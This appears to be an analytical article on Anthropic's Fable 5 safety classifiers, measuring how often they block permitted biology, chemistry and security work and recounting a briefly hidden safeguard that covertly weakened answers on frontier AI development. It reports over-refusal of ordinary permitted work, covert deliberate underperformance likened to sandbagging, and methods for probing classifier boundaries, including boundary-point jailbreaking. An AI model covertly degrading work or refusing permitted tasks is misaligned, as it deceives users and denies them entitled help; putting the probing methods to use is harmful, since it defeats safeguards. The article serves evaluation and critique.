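|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked and a wide cyber margin | Many false positives |
| July 1 | A stricter cyber classifier | More flags on routine coding and debugging |
| August 7 | A biology classifier retrained on rewritten rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 allows vulnerability finding in source code | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |
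| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The first change, in July, made the safeguards stricter. On June 12 the US government had put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic withdrew both models and trained a classifier to block the researchers' technique. It also found in tests that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

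*H* was close to zero for these requests, so the rule above gave Anthropic little reason to block them, but it still did. The rule omits the risk of a government taking the model off the market, which was probably the risk that mattered most that month. Anthropic already meant to block this behavior as a precaution, so its policy was no stricter than before, but the classifier enforced it more thoroughly and became less accurate on permitted coding.

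In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed content from restricted content, to describe benign uses in detail so that the classifier could let them through. The company asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The new classifier allowed questions about symptoms and lab results, biology lessons, and some clinical work by healthcare professionals far more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

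Suppose 1,000 biology requests fell back after the June launch. With an 85% reduction, about 150 of them would still fall back under the new classifier. If that classifier still blocks everything dual-use or harmful, at most 150 of the original 1,000 requests were dual-use or harmful, and at least 850 were requests Anthropic was willing to answer two months later.

Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a narrower safety margin. Better accuracy made this possible, because a classifier that can tell a lecture from a research protocol needs less of a buffer between them. But "generally triggered" allows exceptions. If the new classifier misses dual-use requests that the old one caught, part of the 85% drop comes from weaker protection. Anthropic's announcement includes no before-and-after figure for missed requests.

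In September, Anthropic openly changed the policy with Fable 5.1. The company now lets anyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but still blocks the same work on compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. However, attackers can read open-source code as easily as its maintainers can. If the Amazon researchers worked from source code, the new policy would allow most of what they got Fable 5 to do in June, but not the exploit.

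According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. A policy change and an accuracy gain can produce that figure in very different proportions. Here are two invented ways for 100 interventions to become 40:

| Kind of work blocked | Mostly policy | Mostly accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities in source code | 50 → 0 | 10 → 0 |
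| Ordinary defensive coding | 20 → 10 | 60 → 10 |
| Building exploits | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 |
| Total | 100 → 40 | 100 → 40 |

In the left-hand case, 50 of the 60 avoided interventions come from the new permission. In the right-hand case, only 10 do.

In a separate test, Anthropic took cyber-related traffic from two older Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. Anthropic had already meant to allow secure coding and patching, so this is good evidence of better accuracy. Fable 5.1 also resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5, so the drop doesn't seem to come just from a higher threshold. But Anthropic hasn't said how much of the 60% comes from each cause.

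Axios lists the 85% biology figure alongside the 60%, as if both were new. According to the system card, Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so the 85% figure is almost certainly the August improvement announced again.

In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in early testing across three of Anthropic's products, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Together, these reductions cut blocks by about 55%. If the two subjects account for nearly all blocks, cybersecurity must have made up about three-quarters of them under Fable 5.1, because 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

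Pogorelec mentions no change in policy. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop in fallbacks is therefore probably due to better accuracy or a narrower margin. Combining the biology figures gives 15 fallbacks in August and 9 in November for every 100 at launch, but this is a rough estimate because the figures come from different tests and the model changed in between.

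### The argument over who pays

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the choice as weighing access against the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic says its approach gave people more access. A broad, crude classifier was ready in June, and waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model for everyone by "weeks or months". Programmers, lawyers and history students got Fable 5 earlier because Anthropic was willing to over-block biologists' requests.

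Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, defended this over-blocking at launch, when the safeguards were triggering on perhaps 5% of typical requests and sending them to Opus. He argued that users might prefer 1%, but the realistic alternative was sending every request to Opus. He still wanted Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

This is a good reply to people who use Fable in an app, where a blocked request still gets an answer. It is weaker for developers on the Messages API, where Anthropic blocks flagged requests by default, and for anyone whose long task changes models halfway through. It has also weakened with time, because five months after launch, at the long end of "weeks or months", most professional biology was still blocked for anyone Anthropic had not vetted.

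Anthropic also argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a false positive is merely frustrating. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. But a large enough *H* would justify blocking anything, including the blood test. Anthropic clearly doesn't reason that way, since it moved the line in August, but it hasn't published what limits its blocking.

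Critics can also argue that *B* is larger than "frustrating" suggests. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The $10 in the example covers only the user's time. If one wrongful block in a million delays a treatment and costs patients $1 billion, *B* rises by $1,000. With *H* at $1 billion, the expected harm from answering the question about how viruses enter cells is $1,000, while blocking it now costs about $1,010, so the provider should answer it.

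Anthropic can reply that Opus 5 still helps these scientists and that vetted ones can apply for looser safeguards, so the real loss is much smaller than a whole treatment. That is probably right for most of them. But the critics' estimate of *B* is as hard to check as Anthropic's estimate of *H*, and Anthropic loses money when customers leave but not when a drug arrives a year late. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

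People objected most loudly to one company making these choices when the safeguard was against building rival AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and switched to visible fallback. Willison welcomed the switch but thought it would be much better to drop the category entirely. His position is easy to understand, because in this case Anthropic estimates the harm and also competes with the people it restricts.

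Anthropic has responded to the broader complaint by saying that it doesn't want to decide alone. It has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and it let the Commerce Department's AI testing center examine its cyber safeguards. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. It doesn't measure how much permitted work a fix would block, although the July fix blocked more permitted work than before.

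## Measuring how often permitted requests are blocked

Whether over-blocking is acceptable depends partly on what share of permitted requests the classifiers block. Published figures for Claude Fable 5 range from 0.01% to 100%, mostly because testers counted different things or sent different kinds of requests.

### Three rates

Let TP, FP, TN and FN be the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Then

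false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

flag rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests, and 20 of them break its rules. Its classifier blocks 18 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 permitted requests. The false-positive rate is 49/980, or 5%. The flag rate is 67/1,000, or 6.7%. Precision is 18/67, or 27%. These results could be accurately reported as wrongly blocking 5% of permitted requests or as being wrong in 73% of blocks.

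A provider can measure only the flag rate from live traffic, because its logs record which requests the system blocked but not which ones the policy allows. To find that out, a person or a stronger model has to read and label a sample of requests.

Labeling a few hundred blocked requests is enough for a rough estimate. If reviewers read 400 random ones and find that the policy allowed 300, precision is about 25%. The false-positive rate is then

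false-positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − π)

where π is the share of all requests that the policy forbids. When π is small, the false-positive rate in this example is about three-quarters of the flag rate. Missed attacks are much harder to count. If one in 100,000 unblocked requests is an attack, reviewers have to read about 100,000 of them to find one.

Anthropic has the data to measure how often its safeguards block permitted requests. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, and one reason it gave was to find and reduce false positives. It doesn't appear to have published a precision figure for Fable's safeguards.

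Very different systems can have the same flag rate, so the rate can't distinguish them without labels. The table is for a hypothetical classifier that flags 5% of sessions and catches 95% of the prohibited ones.

| Share of sessions that are prohibited | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 3.2% | 38% |
| 4% | 1.3% | 76% |

The flag rate limits how high the false-positive rate can be. If the system flags 5% of sessions and 96% of sessions are permitted, the false-positive rate can't exceed 5/96, or about 5.2%, even if every flag is wrong.

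### When attacks are rare

Suppose one request in 100,000 is prohibited, and the classifier detects 95% of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of permitted ones. That false-positive rate is close to the flag rate in Anthropic's trial of Constitutional Classifiers++, whose predecessor refused 0.38% of traffic.

Suppose ten million requests include 100 prohibited ones, and the system blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 0.05% of the 9,999,900 permitted requests, which is about 5,000. Precision is 95/5,095, or 1.9%, so about 98% of the blocks are wrong.

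Catching more prohibited requests would barely raise precision. Catching all 100 would raise it only to 2.0%, whereas lowering the false-positive rate to 0.005% would raise it to 16%.

A classifier with 1.9% precision can still be worth running, because it stops 95 of 100 attacks and interrupts one permitted request in 2,000. But the provider should not treat a single block as evidence against the user. If it suspended the sender of every blocked request, nearly all the people it suspended would have done nothing wrong.

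The assumption that prohibited requests are rare is reasonable for nerve agents, but less so for Fable's cyber and biology safeguards, because Anthropic's policy in those areas also forbids common professional work such as penetration testing and virology. If one request in 200 is prohibited, the same classifier has a precision of about 90%. A provider can therefore raise the classifier's precision by forbidding more, without answering any more requests.

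### From requests to people

A rate per request understates how often a heavy user runs into the system. If each permitted request has a probability *p* of being blocked, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one block in *n* requests is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of a permitted request being blocked, *p*, is 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 permitted requests has a 39% chance of being blocked at least once. A programmer using an AI agent can send that many in a few days.

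The same formula converts a rate per request into a rate per session. At a rate of 0.05% per request, a session of 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one block. "0.05% of requests" and "nearly 5% of sessions" could therefore describe the same classifier.

Errors aren't independent, because people send similar requests day after day. If 1,000 users each send 1,000 permitted requests and 500 of those requests are wrongly blocked at random, about 393 users have at least one block, and few have more than two. If the 500 blocks instead fall evenly on ten toxicologists, each of them has 50 and the other 990 users have none. The average false positive rate is 0.05% in both cases, but the toxicologists' rate in the second case is 5%.

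A user's profession affects how often they are blocked mainly through its vocabulary and subject matter. For example, the probe Google selected for Gemini flagged harmless security prompts almost ten times as often as ordinary ones. Product design can further concentrate false positives on the same users. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, files and web search results. An epidemiologist whose stored notes mention pathogens may therefore trigger the checks in every new conversation. If a user switches back to Fable after a fallback, the original request is still in the conversation and can cause another fallback.

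The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes an extreme case. Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 blocked inputs like "Hello". He said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session on his account. The greeting can't have triggered the classifier, so something else the tool had loaded probably did. A flag rate near 100% on one account has no visible effect on an average over millions.

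### "Less than 5% of sessions"

At launch, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that its early data showed no fallback in more than 95%. In the same announcement, it explained that it had arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back. Both statements can be true because the overall flag rate is an average weighted by how common each kind of work is:

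flag rate = Σ (share of sessions in subject *i* × flag rate in subject *i*)

Here is an invented mix.

| Subject | Share of sessions | Flag rate within subject | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 2% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Security | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Everything else | 96% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.7% |

In this example, a biologist never gets an answer from Fable, but the company can still report that more than 96% of sessions have no fallback.

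The overall flag rate also falls if the affected users stop using the model. If half of the biologists take their work elsewhere, it drops from 3.7% to 2.7%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

The Register asked Anthropic to quantify refusals but got no immediate response, so it couldn't tell whether the true false-positive rate was above or below 5%. If Anthropic's figure is right, the false-positive rate per session can't be much above 5%, because the figure also includes correct flags. But this limit applies only to the average over all users, so the rate for a particular profession could be higher.

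Outside evaluators found much higher flag rates because their tests contain more science and more difficult technical work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, compares several of their results. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, and on 9% of the difficult academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests in that index. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, its evaluators reported about 35%. Vals AI, another benchmarking company, reported close to 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

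None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because the evaluators didn't sort the flagged tasks into permitted and forbidden ones. But many of the flags were probably false positives in the broad sense that includes the safety margin, since benchmark designers rarely set out to write forbidden requests and most of Artificial Analysis's fallbacks were on science questions.

### Sets of harmless prompts

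Testers can avoid labeling live traffic by sending only requests they already know are harmless, so that every block is an error. XSTest and OR-Bench work this way, using harmless prompts that sound alarming. XSTest has 250 of these prompts, and OR-Bench has about 80,000, most of them written by language models.

These sets are useful for comparing classifiers on the same prompts, but they are poor predictors of what customers will experience. Their prompts were chosen because they are likely to cause mistakes, so the error rate should be far higher than on ordinary traffic. They also reflect their creators' judgment of what is harmless, which may differ from a provider's policy. A general set also contains few questions that a working virologist or malware analyst would ask.

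Google's security prompts and Anthropic's defensive coding sessions cover a narrower range of requests. Anthropic's sessions came from real traffic, which is more representative than invented prompts, but outsiders can't collect it.

The size of a set limits what it can show. If a classifier blocks none of *n* harmless prompts, its true rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

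(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a classifier blocks none of *n* harmless prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A classifier that blocks none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts could therefore still have a false positive rate as high as 1.2%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless prompts without a single block.

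Anthropic's own set of harmless prompts is large enough to measure how often permitted requests are refused. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested it on these prompts, which concern sensitive subjects across 16 areas of its usage policy. The model refused 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% on claude.ai, where it also had a long set of standing instructions. The published margins of error imply that the test included roughly 38,000 responses.

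The 0.01% refusal rate can coexist with near-total blocking in biology because of what the test counted as a refusal. Anthropic ran Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active, and counted the prompts that the model "declined to engage with". A harmless question that fell back to Opus 4.8 and got an answer there presumably counted as answered. Mythos 5, tested without these safeguards, refused 0.03%, so the classifiers added no measurable refusals. The test is good evidence that the model itself rarely refuses harmless prompts, but it provides almost no evidence about how often the classifiers send such prompts to another model.

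Anthropic ran the same test with prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but published only the combined rates, which don't show whether errors differ by language. If each language had the same number of prompts, a combined rate of 0.49% could mean 0.49% in every language, or 3.4% in Hindi and zero in the other six. A classifier trained mostly on English attacks might work unevenly across languages, as did an SAE feature labeled as detecting living rooms, which worked far better in English than in French. No published test appears to compare Fable's false positives across languages.

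### The MMLU test of Fable 5

The most useful outside test of a single subject is small. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes how its testers sent Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They grouped the subjects into three bands:

- **Unrelated to any safeguard**: high-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.
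- **Close to a safeguarded subject**: high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine.
- **Expected to trigger a block**: virology and computer security.

Each question ran as a separate Claude Code process, so one question could not affect the next. The testers instructed the model to reply with only the letter of its answer. A script counted a block whenever Claude Code returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy, so the count did not depend on the testers' judgment. The testers then repeated the whole procedure with Opus 4.8 as a control.

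Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, including every virology question, so neither the prompts nor the software caused the blocks.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 82–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% |
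| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–18% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–6% |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 28–45% |

The ranges are not in the original document. Where Fable 5 blocked some questions but not all, they are 95% confidence intervals from Wilson's formula:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For 43 of 120, *p* is 0.358 and the interval runs from 27.8% to 44.7%. Where Fable 5 blocked no questions or all of them, the ranges come from the exact version of the rule of three. The formulas treat the questions as a random sample of their subject, which the first 15 are not, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

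The 36% figure depends on which subjects the testers chose, so it doesn't estimate what users experience. It would have been 100% if the test had covered only biology, and zero if it had covered only mathematics. It also includes 11 questions on virology, which Anthropic means to restrict. Without the two subjects that the testers expected to trigger blocks, 32 of 90 questions were blocked, again 36%. In the three subjects close to a safeguard, 32 of 45 were blocked, or 71%.

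Those 32 blocks are hard to justify individually as reducing risk. The blocked questions included one about natural selection among giraffes, one about how long muscles take to rebuild phosphocreatine, an energy store, after hard exercise, and one about how many phases can coexist in a mixture of three components. But Anthropic had chosen a very broad safety margin at launch, so the test confirms that the margin was broad and doesn't show that the classifier failed to do what its designers wanted.

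The testers emphasize that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, with 15 of 15 questions blocked compared with 11 of 15. This could easily be luck, since a gap at least this large would turn up about 10% of the time if the classifier were equally likely to block both subjects. The evidence is much firmer for their broader point that the classifier wasn't distinguishing lessons from research.

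The result for computer security is more surprising, because Vals AI reported nearly total refusal on cybersecurity questions. The MMLU questions test textbook knowledge, and the testers suggest the cyber classifier may react to code and operations rather than concepts. With only 15 questions, the true refusal rate could be as high as 18%.

The numbers are also a snapshot, which is the testers' first caveat. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that in launch week, "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model on Wednesday but got a normal answer later that week. Anthropic's August update, which cut biology fallbacks by 85%, was also supposed to unblock school biology, among other subjects, so the 15 of 15 result almost certainly no longer holds. The testers list their questions and code, so anyone could check by rerunning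 the 120 questions. Running translated versions would give a first measure of differences by language.

### Runs with the safeguards on and off

A paired run gives the same tasks to the same model twice, once with the safeguards and once without. It measures the loss of performance as well as the number of flags, which matters when a weaker model answers flagged requests.

The main example is Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model scored 84.3% with its safeguards (as Fable 5) and 88.0% without them (as Mythos 5). Anthropic ran 89 tasks five times each, and 20.9% of the 445 attempts, or about 93, fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through.

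The loss on the flagged attempts was larger than the 3.7-point average. If the other attempts went equally well on both models, it averaged 3.7/0.209, or about 18 points. This is more than the general difference between the two models, since Opus 4.8 by itself scored 82.7%, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. Either Opus does especially badly on the flagged tasks, or changing models halfway through lowers the score further.

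Chance may also have contributed to the 3.7-point gap. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.8 to 8.2 points. Using the same tasks for both models should narrow that range, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate by how much without results for each task. The flags were probably also clustered by task. Each task ran five times, so the 93 flagged attempts could have come from as few as 19 of the 89 tasks.

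Anthropic doesn't specify how many of the 93 flags were mistakes, and some of the tasks may involve work that its cyber policy forbids. So 20.9% is the flag rate on one benchmark, not a false-positive rate.

Outsiders can't run this comparison because they need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos 5. They can instead run Fable 5 once with a fallback model and score the results in two ways, first accepting the fallback model's answers and then counting them as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Vals AI did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards must therefore have triggered on at least 37.6% of the attempts, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, gave the correct answer on that many.

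The higher score is closer to what a user gets in a chat app, and the lower one is closer to what a developer gets through the Messages API without setting up a fallback. Neither shows how well Fable would have done on the flagged questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists Terminal-Bench 2.1 and three academic tests (GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU) as the benchmarks refusals mainly affected.

### Measurements since September

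Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports repeat tests on the next version. A fallback model took over in 23 of 267 attempts (8.6%) on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The score was 85.02% with the fallback answers and 79.03% without them, so the fallback model completed 16 of the 23.

The share of affected attempts is about 59% lower than the 20.9% that Anthropic measured for Fable 5. Axios reported a similar figure, a reduction of roughly 60% in cyber interventions for some users. However, Vals AI and Anthropic used different settings, so the match may be a coincidence.

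The improvement is hard to see on SRE Bench, a benchmark named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. This work is similar to that of the developer whose login service keeps crashing, and much of it is probably permitted. Vals AI found that 195 of the benchmark's 262 tasks, or 74%, needed a fallback model. The score was 22.90% with the fallback answers and 10.69% without them. The same safeguards had a small effect on subjects far from hacking. Counting fallback answers as failures lowered the score on a legal research benchmark by about one point.

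Biologists were still much worse off. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, ran Fable 5.1 on biology tasks 10,552 times when the model came out. The model refused all of the long tasks and nearly all of those about therapeutics and biosecurity. On one drug-related benchmark, it answered 7 of 100.

Refusals depended on the type of task. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on how viruses evade immunity or how bacteria resist antibiotics, which Anthropic's policy treats as dual-use. It also refused some analyses of human genomes, such as how a genetic variant affects a patient's response to a drug, where the risk is much less clear. It never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice, and it rarely refused to write code for standard data processing.

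The refusal rate also depended on the software used to run the model. When LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 on the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, the model refused 49.3% of the time through the program Pi and 16.8% of the time through Claude Code, although the biology in the tasks was the same. LatchBio doesn't establish the cause, but the classifiers check everything the model reads, and each program supplies its own instructions and tool output. A flag rate measured in one program may therefore differ by a factor of three in another.

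Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. In 40% of these late refusals, it had opened a file in a format biologists use for single-cell data. Testing with harmless one-line prompts can't detect errors like these, because nothing in the opening request triggers the classifier.

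LatchBio's findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's help page, which lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026 but gives no figures. The ranking affects what customers pay, because Anthropic charges for requests blocked in those categories before the model has written anything, but not for the equivalent blocks in cybersecurity.

Anthropic doesn't count blocks on dual-use research as errors, which is part of the explanation. The choice of denominator may explain more. Suppose a classifier receives a million permitted requests, 2,000 of them about biology, and wrongly blocks 500 of the biology requests and nothing else. Its false-positive rate is 0.05% of all permitted requests, but 25% of permitted biology requests. Anthropic doesn't specify which rate its ranking uses.

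## Telling users that they have been restricted

Vals AI and LatchBio could count how often Fable's safeguards triggered because they could see each refusal and each switch to another model. But when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, one of its safeguards made the model's answers to certain requests worse without any visible sign. A user who got a weak answer could not tell whether the model had reached the limit of its ability or Anthropic had intervened.

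### The hidden safeguard

Anthropic's launch announcement on June 9 listed three subjects that would make Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs). The company promised to tell users whenever this happened. It mentioned a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after launch, quotes that section in full and calls its absence from the announcement misleading.

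In section 1.5, Anthropic gave three examples of work it wanted to limit: building pipelines for a new model's main training run, building the systems that spread training over many chips, and designing the chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by modifying the prompt, steering the activations or adding a small set of fine-tuned weights. Anthropic would not tell the user, and it expected hardly any other change in the model's behavior.

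Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 could speed up other AI developers who lacked comparable safeguards. The company's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3,000 requests in every ten million, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. This is a flag rate, not a false-positive rate. If all the affected requests came from those organizations, the rate within them would be

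share of their requests affected = 0.03% / their share of all traffic

If the affected organizations together send 0.1% of all traffic, 30% of their requests would be weakened. If they are heavy users and send 1%, the figure would be 3%. Most customers would never encounter the safeguard, but a few might encounter it every day.

### What people objected to

The backlash began within hours, and Goldman collected many of the complaints. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who until recently led open-model work at the research institute AI2, objects mainly to the secrecy. He accepts that Anthropic is entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology with visible classifiers, even oversensitive ones, and asks why it didn't do the same for AI research. He calls a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". Because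 his job is building models, he concludes that he can't trust Fable 5 with his work.

Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, worried about the credibility of AI safety as a whole. He wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety is hype "to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

Jeremy Howard, of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while making it worse for everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and the company's lead would grow. He proposed instead that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier development and let everyone else have it. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, feared that the safeguard would also hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

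Telling users about the restriction would answer Lambert's main complaint but not Howard's, because Anthropic would still be the only company with full use of the model.

According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, almost none of the author's friends in safety research could work out whether their research would trigger the safeguard, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. Much of their work, such as training models to be safer or studying models' internal features, is close to frontier development. The terms of service didn't help, because the consumer version bans developing competing products and gives training any machine-learning model as an example.

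The hidden safeguard also resembled a behavior that safety researchers try to prevent and build tests to catch, in which a model appears to help while deliberately holding back. In the same system card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. With the safeguard, even a model fully aligned with Anthropic's wishes could have behaved this way toward its user.

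### The reversal

On June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. It revised the system card on June 11. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers would receive a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company warned users that they might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

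Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports two reasons, the ban on building competing models, which Anthropic called standard in the industry, and national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic didn't want adversaries to use Claude to optimize their own chips. The original section 1.5 mentioned chip design but not foreign adversaries, so users learned of the national security reason only after they complained.

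Lambert praised the speed of the change in a note added to his article, but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### The argument for silence

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's fullest explanation. Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly with "very few false positives".

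Probing works because every notice gives the attacker information. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, running gradually from harmless to forbidden. If the system announces each block, the attacker can try the middle version, discard half the list, and repeat. In about ten tries, the attacker will find the most useful version that still gets through. The UK AI Security Institute used this kind of feedback in a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which searches for prompts that defeat Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and checks whether the classifier flags each attempt.

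With silent weakening, the attacker has to judge whether an answer is worse than it should be. If the safeguard lowers the success rate on a coding task from 80% to 60%, the attacker needs about 60 runs of each version to detect the drop reliably:

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 62

Here 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real drop. Ten rounds of testing, plus a baseline, would take nearly 700 runs instead of ten.

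This protection depends on the damage being subtle, but a silent safeguard becomes easier to notice as it becomes more effective. If the safeguard cut the success rate from 80% to 10%, a handful of runs would expose it. Lowering the rate only to 60% would leave a rival lab with most of the help it wanted, since the lab could try again when the code failed.

Two commenters on the essay disagreed about how much this would hinder a serious adversary. One expected Chinese developers to learn the pattern within hours and then treat weakened answers like refusals. The other replied that someone who had never seen the unrestricted model do AI research might find it hard to recognize the restricted version. The reply is more convincing for new kinds of work than for tasks with a measurable result, such as code speed.

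The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic used visible fallback for cyberattacks. If silence makes a safeguard harder to defeat, it would seem most valuable there, since Fable could pretend to search for vulnerabilities and report none. Anthropic may have had more time to make the cyber classifier robust, which would fit its explanation, but then silence was a way to launch sooner rather than the better design.

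### Do visible safeguards have to misfire more often?

In its explanation, Anthropic claims that attackers can find the boundary of a visible safeguard and work just inside it, so the safeguard needs a wider safety margin, which causes more false positives.

Suppose requests to build a frontier model normally score at least 0.8 on a classifier. An attacker who is told about each block can keep rewording a request until it gets through, and can lower its score by up to 0.3 before the answer stops being useful. To stop this attacker, the provider has to set its threshold at 0.5. An attacker who gets no notice doesn't know when to stop rewording, and might lower the score by only 0.1. The provider could then set the threshold at 0.7, and permitted requests that score between 0.5 and 0.7 would no longer be blocked.

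The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is unknown and depends on how many people are really probing. One commenter on the essay gave some anecdotal support, reporting a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect math in a published machine-learning paper. The commenter said Opus did the work well enough that they would have missed the switch without the notice.

However, later evidence suggests that a visible safeguard can become fairly precise within three months. The classifier for frontier model development had been visible since June, and by September 2026 Anthropic listed that category among those with its lowest false-positive rates. But Anthropic gives no figures, and it compares this classifier with its other visible ones, not with the silent version.

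The number of flags alone can't settle the question. The table shows an invented example.

| Per 100,000 requests | Flagged | Really frontier development | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent classifier | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Visible classifier, if Anthropic is right | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Visible classifier, if it just catches more | 100 | 90 | 10 |

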